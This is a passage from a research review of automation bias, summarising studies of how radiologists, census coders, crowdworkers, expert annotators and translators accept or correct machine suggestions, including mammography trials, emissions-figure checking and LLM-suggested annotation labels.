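Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds matter because they include those that readers missed. Their number did not fall statistically significantly, but the trial met its criterion for showing that AI-supported reading was no worse. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

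Radiologists in MASAI may have missed cancers because the software left them unmarked, while catching more of the cancers it did mark, so the trial does not show that they resisted wrong suggestions. The AI group had about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, counting both those found at screening and those found later. Suppose the software misses 2 of these 8, and each miss lowers the radiologists' chance of detecting that cancer by 32 percentage points, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. Radiologists would then detect 0.64 fewer cancers per 1,000 women. If correct marks raise detection of the other 6 by 15 points, radiologists would detect 0.90 more, for a net gain. If the software missed 4 of the 8, the same reactions would lead to 1.28 fewer detections from its misses and only 0.60 more from its correct marks.

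The experiments contained far more wrong suggestions than radiologists would normally see in a screening programme. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the opening cases, and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms that Taib and colleagues chose. The largest reported losses in accuracy also come only from cases with wrong suggestions, so they leave out any gains from correct ones.

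The mix of cases also changes the baseline. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists reread 758 mammograms from past screening as one list. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Test list, without AI | 81% | 67% |
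| Test list, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Readers of the test list suspected cancer much more readily than the original readers, probably because they gradually noticed how common it was in the list. They were also different people and had less information about each woman, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole difference. The AI, which its users had calibrated for ordinary screening, made them less ready to suspect cancer, as in ordinary screening. With it, they caught 23 fewer cancers and cleared 71 more healthy women.

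A fall in sensitivity on a list full of cancers therefore doesn't establish that sensitivity would fall in practice. Even with AI, these readers caught more of the cancers than the original screeners had. The same caution applies to the study by Taib and colleagues. Before seeing any marks, their readers wrongly suspected cancer in most of the 14 healthy cases with false marks. Readers that suspicious may find cancers they would pass over on a normal working day, which gives them more correct findings to abandon when the software doesn't mark a cancer.

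People also miss more targets as targets become rarer, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025). He put the prevalence of cancer in North American screening at about 0.4%. A 60-case experiment can't measure how strongly radiologists react to a missing mark after months of mostly correct ones.

### What experience protects against

Experienced readers are less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but how much experience helps depends on the kind of error. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans, ten of which had a false alarm from the AI. They read each scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart.

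Without AI, the three inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 judgements. With AI, they did so in 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions. Readers with intermediate experience gave it 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

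The inexperienced readers also gained the most. They found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The very experienced readers had little room to improve. All three groups worked faster with AI.

A similar divide appeared among trainees. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast cases that a language model had written and two radiologists had checked. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate of cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

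Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a suitable estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. For malignant cases, the figures were 92% and 48%. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%, a difference of one answer. Both versions used the same cases, so unequal difficulty doesn't explain the gaps. But the study had no unaided condition, so it can't show how much of the junior residents' 32-point gap came from gains with suitable estimates and how much from losses with misleading ones.

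The tasks were very different, which may explain why senior residents resisted wrong suggestions when radiologists with 15 years' experience in the study by Dratsch and colleagues did not. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, and the misleading estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the suitable ones, so someone who knew the guidelines could see that the estimate did not fit the description. The radiologists had to judge images on a scale whose neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart.

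Experience seems to be less of an advantage when the AI's errors are smaller. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, with 30% of the AI's categories shifted by one step. When the AI's answer came first, the least experienced readers followed 41.7% of the altered suggestions and the most experienced followed 30.0%. Each of those groups had only two people, so the exact difference is unreliable.

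Missing marks are harder to guard against than false alarms because an expert can examine and dismiss a false alarm, but can only catch an unmarked cancer by searching the whole image as if the software were not there. The experienced readers in the study by Taib and colleagues handled false alarms well but still missed many more cancers when the software did not mark them. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna drew attention to this contrast in an editorial that Hall (2026) summarises in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

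Radiologists who are better at resisting wrong suggestions do not necessarily benefit more from AI overall. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same chest X-ray research as Agarwal and colleagues. The size of the AI's errors predicted who benefited from AI, but years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not. The finding on experience is compatible with the aneurysm results, because a less experienced reader can lose more from wrong suggestions but gain more from right ones, and end up with the same net benefit. The participants were qualified professionals, so the study provides little evidence about trainees.

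Radiologists who were less accurate without AI did not reliably benefit more from it. When Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more. But a radiologist who has bad luck on some cases will tend to do better on them the second time, with or without AI. When the researchers used separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

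Specialist training may matter more than years of experience. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection to about the level of breast specialists. The generalists had a median of 19 years' experience, and the specialists had 11.

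## Crowdworkers checking machine-extracted figures with planted errors

Statistical offices had trouble with reviewers who accepted wrong answers long before AI suggestions were common. Census forms contain written answers, such as a description of someone's job, and a clerk called a coder gives each answer a number from an official list of categories. A second clerk, the verifier, then checks the coder's work. Survey researchers call this dependent verification if the verifier can see the coder's number. In independent verification, the verifier codes the answer without seeing that number, and the office compares the two numbers.

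Dependent verification is much like checking a machine suggestion, except that the suggestion comes from a colleague. Lyberg (1986) reports in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* that the agency's rule of thumb was that verifiers left 50% of wrong codes unchanged. To evaluate the 1965 Swedish census, three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms that had already undergone dependent verification. The table counts a code as wrong if it differed from the one that at least two of them chose.

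| Census item | Wrong codes before verification | Wrong codes after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household | 19 of 1,147 | 9 | 53% |
| Industry | 80 of 548 | 53 | 34% |

The harder item had more errors, and verification removed a smaller share of them. Lyberg thought the figures probably understated how well verification worked, because a code could count as wrong even if one of the three skilled coders had also chosen it.

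Lyberg concluded from the 50% rule that the better coders should do the coding and the weaker ones the verifying. Suppose one group of coders makes errors on 20% of forms and a better group on 10%, and verifiers from either group catch half of the errors. If the better group verifies the weaker group's work, as was usual, 10% of the codes remain wrong. If the weaker group verifies the better group's work, 5% remain wrong. By the same reasoning, a better program would reduce errors more than better reviewers would, but only if skill makes little difference to the share of errors reviewers catch. Lyberg's evaluations suggested that this share was fairly stable, whereas some of the radiology experiments found large differences between novices and experts.

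American health statisticians found a similar imbalance. Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, reported that dependent verifiers agreed with up to 70% of wrong codes but almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. Studies of machine suggestions call the first error undercorrection and the second overcorrection.

Dependent verification did better in a special study of death certificates. *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) put the original coders' error rate at 4.27%, and the dependent verifiers' corrections implied a rate of 3.67%. These verifiers were among the unit's best coders and knew that others would review their work. The study also counted every change they made as an original error, even if both codes were acceptable. Harris and French doubted that an office could get such good results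 in daily work without losing the cost advantage of dependent verification.

The problem also affects lists. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing*, field workers updating an existing list of homes tended not to add missing homes or delete wrong entries.

### From survey coding to AI suggestions

In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) looked for the psychological causes of these missed errors. Beck and colleagues took four principles from that paper and used three to predict how people would handle AI suggestions.

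| Principle | Prediction |
|---|---|
| People try to save mental effort | They will correct less if each correction takes more work |
| People rely on shortcuts, such as first impressions | The first few suggestions will affect how they treat later ones |
| Liking or trusting a source can override reasoning | Attitudes to AI will affect accuracy and how much people correct |
| People expect a system to be logical, not random | None, because the experiment could not observe this expectation |

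They also predicted that a bonus for accuracy would make people less likely to take shortcuts. They registered all four predictions before the experiment.

The material came from an earlier project, described in *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting* (Beck, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025), which used the language model GPT-4 to extract emissions figures from 139 company reports. Two non-experts checked the figures for each report, and experts reviewed the reports on which the non-experts disagreed or were unsure. For the experiment, Beck and colleagues chose ten emissions tables from this collection and wrote the suggestions themselves, basing the wrong ones on GPT-4's typical mistakes. Workers read that the values came from "the AI".

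The gold labels were not fully independent of machine suggestions, because the non-experts had seen GPT-4's figures. Experts never reviewed 83 of the 139 reports, so the collection may contain some GPT-4 errors that both non-experts accepted. Any such errors are unlikely to have affected the experiment much, because the researchers had to study each of the ten tables closely enough to write a suggestion for it.

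The 2,784 participants were US residents on Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. They went through a short tutorial with two examples before they saw the ten tables. The researchers varied three things:

- **Correction:** workers who marked a value as wrong either had to type the right one or did not.
- **First impression:** the first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
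- **Bonus:** the most accurate 10% earned an extra £0.75 on top of the £1.95 payment, or there was no bonus.

Combining these options gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups. This design lets the researchers use every worker in all three comparisons. To test the bonus, for example, they could compare the four groups offered one with the four that were not.

Because the first three tables were part of the experimental treatment, the researchers scored only the other seven. In every group, the suggestions were wrong for four of those seven tables. Accepting every suggestion would therefore score 43%, and rejecting every suggestion would score 57%. The workers averaged about 67%, only about ten points more than they would have scored by rejecting every suggestion without reading the tables.

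### Which errors the workers caught

Detection depended heavily on what was wrong with the suggestion.

| Suggestion | Workers who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: altered digits | 82% |
| Wrong: value from another year or scope | About 77% |
| Wrong: value that broke the extraction rules | 31% |
| Right, but hard to recognise as right | 21% |

A worker can catch altered digits and values from the wrong cell by carefully comparing the suggestion with the table. Catching a violation of the rules takes more understanding. One of the rules shown at the bottom of every screen was that a figure had to cover the whole company. A figure for one country's factories would break this rule even if it matched the table exactly.

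The correct suggestion that 79% of workers marked as wrong came from a table by the technology company BlackBerry. It concerned Scope 2 emissions, which come mainly from purchased electricity. Companies can calculate these from their own electricity contracts (the market-based method) or from the average emissions of the local grid (the location-based method). Workers needed to know the difference to see that the suggested value was right. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers were unlikely to know this and that another table might have been more informative.

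Random guessing would give 50% accuracy on a question with two possible answers, so most workers must have misunderstood these two kinds of case in the same way. Automation bias can't explain the BlackBerry result, because workers who deferred to the AI would have been right. It may not explain the 31% either, because people who don't understand the rules would probably copy the same unsuitable figure from the table even without the AI.

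The experiment cannot show whether the suggestions made workers more or less accurate, because every worker saw them. Beck and colleagues list the lack of an unaided group as a limitation. Without that group, the study measures undercorrection but not over-reliance. The earlier project doesn't provide a baseline either, since its non-experts also started from GPT-4's figures.

The altered digits are the best hint that the suggestions did some harm. People copying a number from a table would seldom write down one that isn't there, but 18% of the workers accepted one. Some of them might have made a different mistake without the suggestion, so the suggestions lowered accuracy on these items by at most 18 percentage points.

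Few workers seem to have scanned the table for the suggested number and stopped when they found it. If many had, they should have missed far more values from the wrong cell than altered digits, but the difference was about 5 points. This comparison is rough because the scored tables contained only four wrong suggestions. Each type of error may have appeared in just one table, and one table may have been harder to read than another.

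Workers also spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds on average) as on right ones (55 seconds), so a project manager could not have used these averages to tell where the errors were.

### The effect of having to type a correction

Survey researchers have long known that people avoid answers that lead to more work. If respondents learn that answering "yes" brings follow-up questions, some start answering "no". Beck and colleagues expected crowdworkers to be similarly reluctant to reject a suggestion when that meant finding and typing another number.

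Workers who had to type the right value rejected fewer suggestions than workers who only had to mark a value as wrong. The abstract describes this as harmful, saying that the requirement "reduced human engagement" and led people to accept more wrong suggestions. But these workers also rejected fewer right suggestions. Their accuracy, which does not depend on what they typed, was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. That difference was statistically significant in the simple comparison, but not in a regression that controlled for the other treatments, demographics, attitudes and time spent. There is therefore no sign that the requirement made workers less accurate overall.

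With four wrong and three right suggestions, the change in accuracy is

**(3 × fall in overcorrection − 4 × rise in undercorrection) ÷ 7**

If undercorrection rose by 3 percentage points and accuracy rose by 2, overcorrection must have fallen by almost 9. If people reacted the same way to a program that was right 90% of the time, the requirement would raise accuracy by about 7.5 points, because many more suggestions would be right and therefore open to overcorrection. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because BlackBerry's table was apparently one of the three with a right suggestion, and much of the fall in overcorrection could have come from that one confusing case.

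Rejections may have fallen for at least two reasons. To avoid typing, workers may have accepted values they still doubted. A worker who doubts the suggested 533 and has to find the right value may also look at the table again and discover that 533 was right, in which case the extra work improves the check. The published results do not separate these explanations.

Beck and colleagues recommend that one group of people judge the suggestions and another group correct those marked as wrong. The accuracy results give little support for this, but the different consequences of the two kinds of mistake do support it. If a second person checks every rejected value, an overcorrection takes extra time but need not produce a bad label, while an undercorrection goes straight into the data. It might therefore make sense to accept more false alarms in a project where missed errors matter most.

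Another option is to make accepting a suggestion take effort too, as Berzak and colleagues did by having reviewers delete a mark on every line they approved. Beck and colleagues did not test anything similar. They caution that ten tables may be too few to show the full effect of the extra typing, which could become more of a burden over a long working day.

### First impressions and the bonus

Workers who started with three wrong suggestions treated later ones almost exactly as workers who started with three right ones did. This was unexpected, since earlier research had found that people rely more on a system if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may have had firm beliefs about AI that three examples could not change, or may have judged each suggestion on its own.

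The treatment may also have been weaker than it looks. Beck and colleagues do not describe any feedback after each answer. Without it, workers could learn that the early suggestions were wrong only by catching the errors themselves, and even then could not be sure. After the third table, all workers saw the same mixture of right and wrong suggestions, so someone who had formed a good impression of the AI could soon have lost it.

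An early impression might have affected the fourth and fifth tables and then faded. The researchers could not check this, because they showed the last seven tables in random order and their software did not record the order. Other work by the group suggests that annotators' behaviour can change during a task. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes an experiment in which annotators became slightly less likely to label statements as hateful or offensive as they went on.

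The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a system is reliable for weeks and then makes a mistake. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct suggestions, but every radiologist saw them, so it can't show whether a good start makes people more trusting either.

The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Beck and colleagues think the workers may already have been doing their best with the knowledge they had, and the low scores on the two hardest kinds of table support this explanation. But the incentive was also small, since a worker with an average chance of finishing in the top 10% could expect to gain 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the basic payment. A larger bonus, or one paid for each error caught, might have a different effect.

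### Attitudes to AI

At least a week before the annotation task, 3,187 people answered six questions about AI and automation. The researchers then invited all of them to the task, which looked like an unrelated job. Only 1,230 completed it, so the researchers recruited another 1,554 workers who had not answered the questions. The results on attitudes therefore cover 44% of the final sample.

People with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. The more sceptical half caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The link between attitudes and accuracy remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental treatments.

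Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics. This is a correlation, since they could randomly assign bonuses but not attitudes, and it does not show that making workers more sceptical would make them more accurate. Sceptical people may also read more carefully or be better with tables, and controlling for time spent removes only part of such differences. The ranking is also uncertain, because a step on an attitude scale is not naturally comparable to a difference between age groups, and the regression linked accuracy to age, sex and ethnicity as well.

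The high share of wrong suggestions, four out of seven, also favoured sceptics. If sceptics rejected 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong suggestions, their accuracy in this experiment would be 1.4 points higher. With a program that is right 90% of the time, the same habit would lower their accuracy by 8 points. The real sceptics may have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but a difference in accuracy at one artificial error rate can't establish that.

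The workers who had not taken the survey performed about as well as those with more favourable views of AI. Beck and colleagues regard the unsurveyed workers as typical of the US crowdworkers an ordinary annotation project would recruit. They recommend measuring attitudes where possible and choosing a varied group. They also suggest that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may miss errors when evaluating their own systems. That is plausible, but AI researchers also know much more about how these systems fail than the workers in this experiment did, and the study can't show whether their favourable views or their knowledge would matter more.

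## Suggested labels for texts with more than one reasonable reading

In many annotation projects, careful people can read the same text in different ways, so the labels can't be checked the way someone who knows the rules can check an emissions figure. For example, in 2022, New Yorkers met in small groups to discuss the pandemic and their vaccination decisions. One speaker praised Phipps, apparently a community organisation, for its children's activities and added, "You come, you get jobs, a lot of places don't do that."

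Annotators could assign several of 20 themes to each quotation. Here "significant impact resources" seems to fit, because the guidelines count employment as such a resource. An annotator could also argue for "trust, rapport and relationships" with a community organisation. A language model suggested only "employers", which the guidelines reserve for workplaces that influenced a health decision. The speaker mentions no decision, but an annotator who sees that label next to a remark about jobs might well accept it anyway. If enough do, employers will look like a more common influence on health decisions than they would have without the suggestion.

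### How far annotators moved toward the model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara used these conversations for the main experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They took 200 quotations from New York and, for a partial replication, another 200 from conversations in Boston. In every condition, five crowdworkers annotated each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels for the New York quotations, one as text headed "Suggested tags", one as text headed "Suggested tags from AI", and one as answers already highlighted in the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose. The ranges cover the three groups that saw suggestions.

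| Workers who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the labels produced the most unanimous decisions. Telling workers that the labels came from AI made little difference, which suggests that they were not deferring to a computer in particular. However, workers who read only "Suggested tags" may have guessed the source.

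The majority vote probably magnified the effect of the suggestions. Suppose each of five workers, judging independently, has a 50% chance of choosing a label. The majority will then choose it half the time. If a suggestion raises each worker's chance to 75%, the majority will choose it 90% of the time.

The suggestions saved no time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. Workers who saw suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness, which may explain the extra time. These workers reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They did no better or worse on questions that checked their understanding, but Schroeder and colleagues had picked these questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers, so scores on them are weak evidence about the harder quotations.

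The preprint reports 410 annotators and three conditions with suggestions, plus controls, while the published abstract reports 350 annotators and four conditions. The difference in conditions is only a matter of counting, since three forms of suggestion and a control make four. The design required 350 people, because seven groups, including the Boston ones and one that saw another model's labels, each annotated 200 quotations five times, and each person was meant to annotate 20. The preprint's higher figure may include people who completed only part of the task or took part in a preliminary exercise.

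### Inflated model scores

Developers often score a model against human labels with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that also appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference labels that the model found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

**F1 = 2 × shared labels ÷ (model's labels + reference labels)**

A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no labels in common.

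One example is the theme "basing decisions on data", one of three personal motives for decisions about vaccination. The unaided workers applied it to 4 quotations. The published scores imply that GPT-4 applied it to 18, including those 4. Measured against the unaided workers' labels, GPT-4 had a precision of 22%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of .36 (8/22). Workers who saw GPT-4's labels as text applied the theme to 19 quotations, 15 of which they shared with GPT-4. GPT-4's F1 rose to .81 (30/37) when measured against these workers' labels, although its labels had not changed.

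GPT-4's average F1 over all 20 themes rose from .47 to .79. This inflation is much larger than the few points parsers gained on trees corrected from their own output. The F1 of Llama 3.1, an open model that gave suggestions to a separate group of workers, rose from .44 to .79. A developer who used the reviewed labels as a test set would conclude that either model was good at this task.

The suggestions would also change what a health department learned about New Yorkers. In the labels made without suggestions, basing decisions on data was a rare motive, far less common than wanting to get back to normal. With suggestions, the two were equally common.

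GPT-4 had not suggested this theme for four of the 19 quotations, whereas the unaided workers had applied it only where GPT-4 also did. The suggestions may have changed what workers took the label to mean, and not just their answers on particular quotations, but four cases are too few to establish that.

### Error or improvement?

Unaided crowdworkers are a weak standard for judging these labels. In the preliminary exercise, their agreement was low to medium, depending on the theme. People working alone with 20 themes to keep in mind may forget some that apply, and a suggestion is then a useful reminder. The instructions may also have caused some disagreement, because the version printed in the preprint uses the same sentence, about a church that helped someone find childcare, as the example for both "civic organisations" and fear of the virus.

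Models can also be better than the people they assist. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a carefully set-up language model was consistently more accurate than linguists in training at annotating evaluative language (words that express attitudes and judgements), and did about as well as a senior researcher. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions in which models are better than human annotators at estimating how a whole group of people would see a text. Schroeder and colleagues used an early version of GPT-4 and gave it no examples, so current models would probably make better suggestions.

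But workers probably moved toward the suggested labels partly because they were shown them, not only because they recognised them as good. In the same study, each group's labels matched those of the model it had seen with an F1 of .79, while GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other at only .62. If both groups had simply moved toward the best answers, their labels should not have matched their own model's so much better than the two models' labels matched each other.

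The labels on the screen may still have been defensible. Several further tests would help to settle the matter:

- The community workers who wrote the list of themes could compare assisted and unaided labels without knowing which were which. They had also labelled quotations from these conversations themselves, and their labels could serve as another reference.
- A new control group could answer yes or no for every theme. If those workers applied "basing decisions on data" about as often as the assisted workers did, the suggestions had mainly reminded people of a theme they would otherwise have overlooked.
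- Researchers could plant labels that such experts had rejected. If workers accepted these nearly as often as good ones, the suggestions were overriding their judgement.

None of these tests would satisfy researchers who reject the idea that each text has one correct label. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) treats disagreement as part of what a subjective task measures. On that view, replacing several defensible readings with one is a loss, even if that one is sensible. This seems right when the purpose is to learn how different people understand a text. It is less convincing when the question is whether a speaker mentioned their employer, since some disagreement will come from annotators overlooking something in the text.

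### When the suggestions carry expert knowledge

An earlier experiment, reported in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Tilman Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), found a clear benefit. (Tilman Beck is not the Beck of the emissions experiment.) In it, 21 students labelled tweets as supporting government measures against the pandemic, rejecting them, mentioning them neutrally or being unrelated to them. The experts who wrote the guidelines had first labelled 200 tweets themselves, and often disagreed until they discussed them. The model that suggested labels was trained on these 200 tweets.

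Each group had seven students. They labelled two batches of 100 tweets, each of which included 30 of the experts' tweets as a check.

| Suggestions | Accuracy on the experts' tweets | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 0.48 |
| From a fixed model | 91% | 0.78 |
| From a model retrained on each student's labels in the second batch | 83% | 0.65 |

The check tweets came from the model's own training data, so the suggestions for them were right 97% of the time for one group and 94% for the other. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than either group's average. With so few wrong suggestions, the experiment gives a rough estimate of g, the gain from right suggestions, but almost no information about l, the loss from wrong ones. On expert-labelled tweets held out of training, the model was right only 68% of the time.

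The size of the gain is also uncertain. In the first batch, both groups with suggestions used the same fixed model, but one was 90% accurate and the other 84%. Chance alone can apparently produce a difference of several percentage points between groups this small.

Tilman Beck and colleagues argue that the students remained critical because they accepted about the same share of suggestions in both batches (73% and then 72% in one group, 68% and then 69% in the other). This is evidence that their trust did not grow as they worked. It gives little evidence of whether they were anchored from the start, because an acceptance rate does not show whether the accepted suggestions were correct. The researchers also removed one student who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. This was sensible for data quality, but it removed the clearest case of over-reliance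 from the results.

The students corrected many of the model's errors. Its most common error was labeling an unrelated tweet as a neutral comment on the measures, such as a joke about a Hamburg bar that had finally got a working door lock. Students using the fixed model corrected this error 99 times. They probably missed some cases, because they still called only 33% of their new tweets unrelated, compared with 40% in the group without suggestions, and used the neutral category more. But the experts had also called fewer tweets unrelated than the unaided students did, so the students using the model may have picked up the experts' broader idea of what counts as a comment.

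The researchers favour the second explanation. The new models they trained on the assisted students' labels predicted the experts' labels at least as well as the one they trained on the unaided students' labels. Suggestions can evidently pass on a reading that experts have agreed on. GPT-4's suggestions in the New York study were not based on such a reading, since it worked only from written instructions.

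### Experts drawing up their own topics

Crowdworkers and students may accept machine suggestions more readily than specialists do. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested four experts in international policy on interviews about AI policy in India. The experts had to decide which topics the interviews covered before labeling them. Two started from a list of 22 topics by GPT-4, and two started without a list.

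The unaided pair finished with 27 topics and the assisted pair with 12. Much of this gap appeared only when each pair merged its lists. Individually, the unaided experts had found 14 and 21 topics, and the assisted experts 14 and 12. The unaided pair then kept everything, while the assisted pair combined and cut topics. With two people on each side, the difference could reflect working style, but the assisted experts mostly edited GPT-4's topics and added few of their own.

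All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of them, including policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended although it came up in only about 6% of the first interviews. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, they might never have thought of that topic.

In the second stage, the experts applied the final list to four new interviews, paragraph by paragraph. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without, so that every interview was labelled both ways.

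| Measure | Experts without suggestions | Experts with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of GPT-4's labels, scored against the experts' | 44.0% | 71.4% |
| Recall of GPT-4's labels, scored against the experts' | 57.7% | 79.5% |
| Experts' speed, in words per minute | 96 | 225 |

The experts' labels moved toward the model's much as the crowdworkers' had, but the experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, excluding one who had been interrupted. Each interview lasted about an hour, so suggestions could save far more reading than they could with a short quotation. The experts thought aloud as they worked, and those with suggestions questioned GPT-4's broad labels at first but became more comfortable with them. Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions biased the experts. The design supports the claim that suggestions changed the labels, but calling the change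 a bias also requires evidence that the unaided labels were better, and nobody compared the two sets of labels blind.

A follow-up, *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), added a warning. Six analysts labelled school improvement plans. Their agreement with the AI was 54.6% when they worked alone, 73.4% with suggestions, and 71.4% with suggestions and instructions to be sceptical because of anchoring. Chance-corrected agreement among the analysts also rose, from 0.57 to about 0.70. The analysts always received the warning last, after using suggestions without it, so it might have worked better on people seeing suggestions for the first time.

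### Does variety disappear?

FrameNet is a database that groups words by the scene, or frame, they bring to mind. Linguists who work with it expect texts to have several readings. In a sentence about children who started going to school this year, for example, "going to school" can describe a movement toward a building or the start of an activity. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025), five annotators labeled Brazilian television news, first from scratch and then by correcting a program's output on different sentences.

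Documents contained an average of 67.9 different frames when people annotated from scratch, 52.7 in the program's uncorrected output and 80.9 when people corrected that output. Belcavello and colleagues take the increase as a sign that suggestions can add variety. However, three of the 12 documents account for almost all of it. In those three, people working from scratch annotated only 35 sentences, compared with 70 in the corrected version. In the other nine, the average was 76.1 frames from scratch and 77.6 after correction. The suggestions seem to have led people to annotate sentences that others had left blank, which is useful but different from seeing more meanings in a sentence.

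The annotators accepted only 6.6% of the program's annotations unchanged. The program usually left out required details, though, and an annotator who added them may still have kept the frame it proposed. Correcting its annotations took an average of 13 minutes per sentence, compared with 15 for starting from scratch, but correcting was much faster for some documents and much slower for others. The study deliberately had no gold labels, and the annotators were also co-authors.

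Variety within a document also differs from variety among annotators, who could use more frames overall and still become more alike in their choices. Measuring variety among annotators requires several people to label the same sentence under the same condition, but here each sentence had only one annotator per condition.

Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, had the same people annotate two sets of English social media comments about housing, the first without help and the second by correcting a language model's labels. The annotators marked how concerned each writer was and what the writer blamed for the cost of housing or thought would improve it. They agreed with each other much more in the second round, and there were significant changes in how often labels were used and which ones appeared together.

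The two rounds used different comments, but this was probably not the main cause of the change, because the model's own labels did not shift in a similar way between the two sets. Practice could still account for some of the extra agreement, because the assisted round came second. Francis and colleagues describe the result as an erosion of human subjectivity. Some of the lost disagreement may instead have come from carelessness, and a rise in agreement alone cannot distinguish carelessness from subjectivity.

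People can also become more consistent without moving away from the usual human reading. In the pilot study *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 annotators mark when events in ambiguous video began and ended and whether they were normal. Suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made annotators more consistent, but their labels stayed about as close to a human consensus as before. The suggestions seem mainly to have standardised the boundaries of events. Two people who disagree by half a second about when an event starts seldom hold different views of it, so a project loses little when they converge. It loses more if they converge on whether the event was normal. An overall measure of closeness to the consensus could miss such a change in a small group of annotators.

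## Translators marking errors in machine translations

In the experiments described so far, people reviewed machine suggestions about sentences, scans and tables. Translators who evaluate machine translations are checking the output of one AI system, and a second system can mark possible errors in it.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks translation systems every year by having people rate their output. In 2025, professional annotators used error span annotation for all but two language pairs (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The annotator highlights each error in a segment (a sentence or paragraph), labels it minor or major, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted". The German version translated "collards"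 as "cabbages" (*Kohlköpfe*) and "chard" as "lard" (*Schmalz*). The annotator marked both words and scored the translation 17.

Annotators spend much of their time looking for errors, so in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had a machine mark errors first. Their marking system, GEMBA, prompts GPT-4 to list the errors in a translation. They wanted it to flag too much rather than too little, because deleting a false alarm is easier than finding an unmarked error. Translators could delete, move or add marks and change their severity, and they always gave the score themselves. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes the annotation tool that WMT uses for its 2026 evaluation, where pre-filled marks are now a standard option.

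### Three times as many marks

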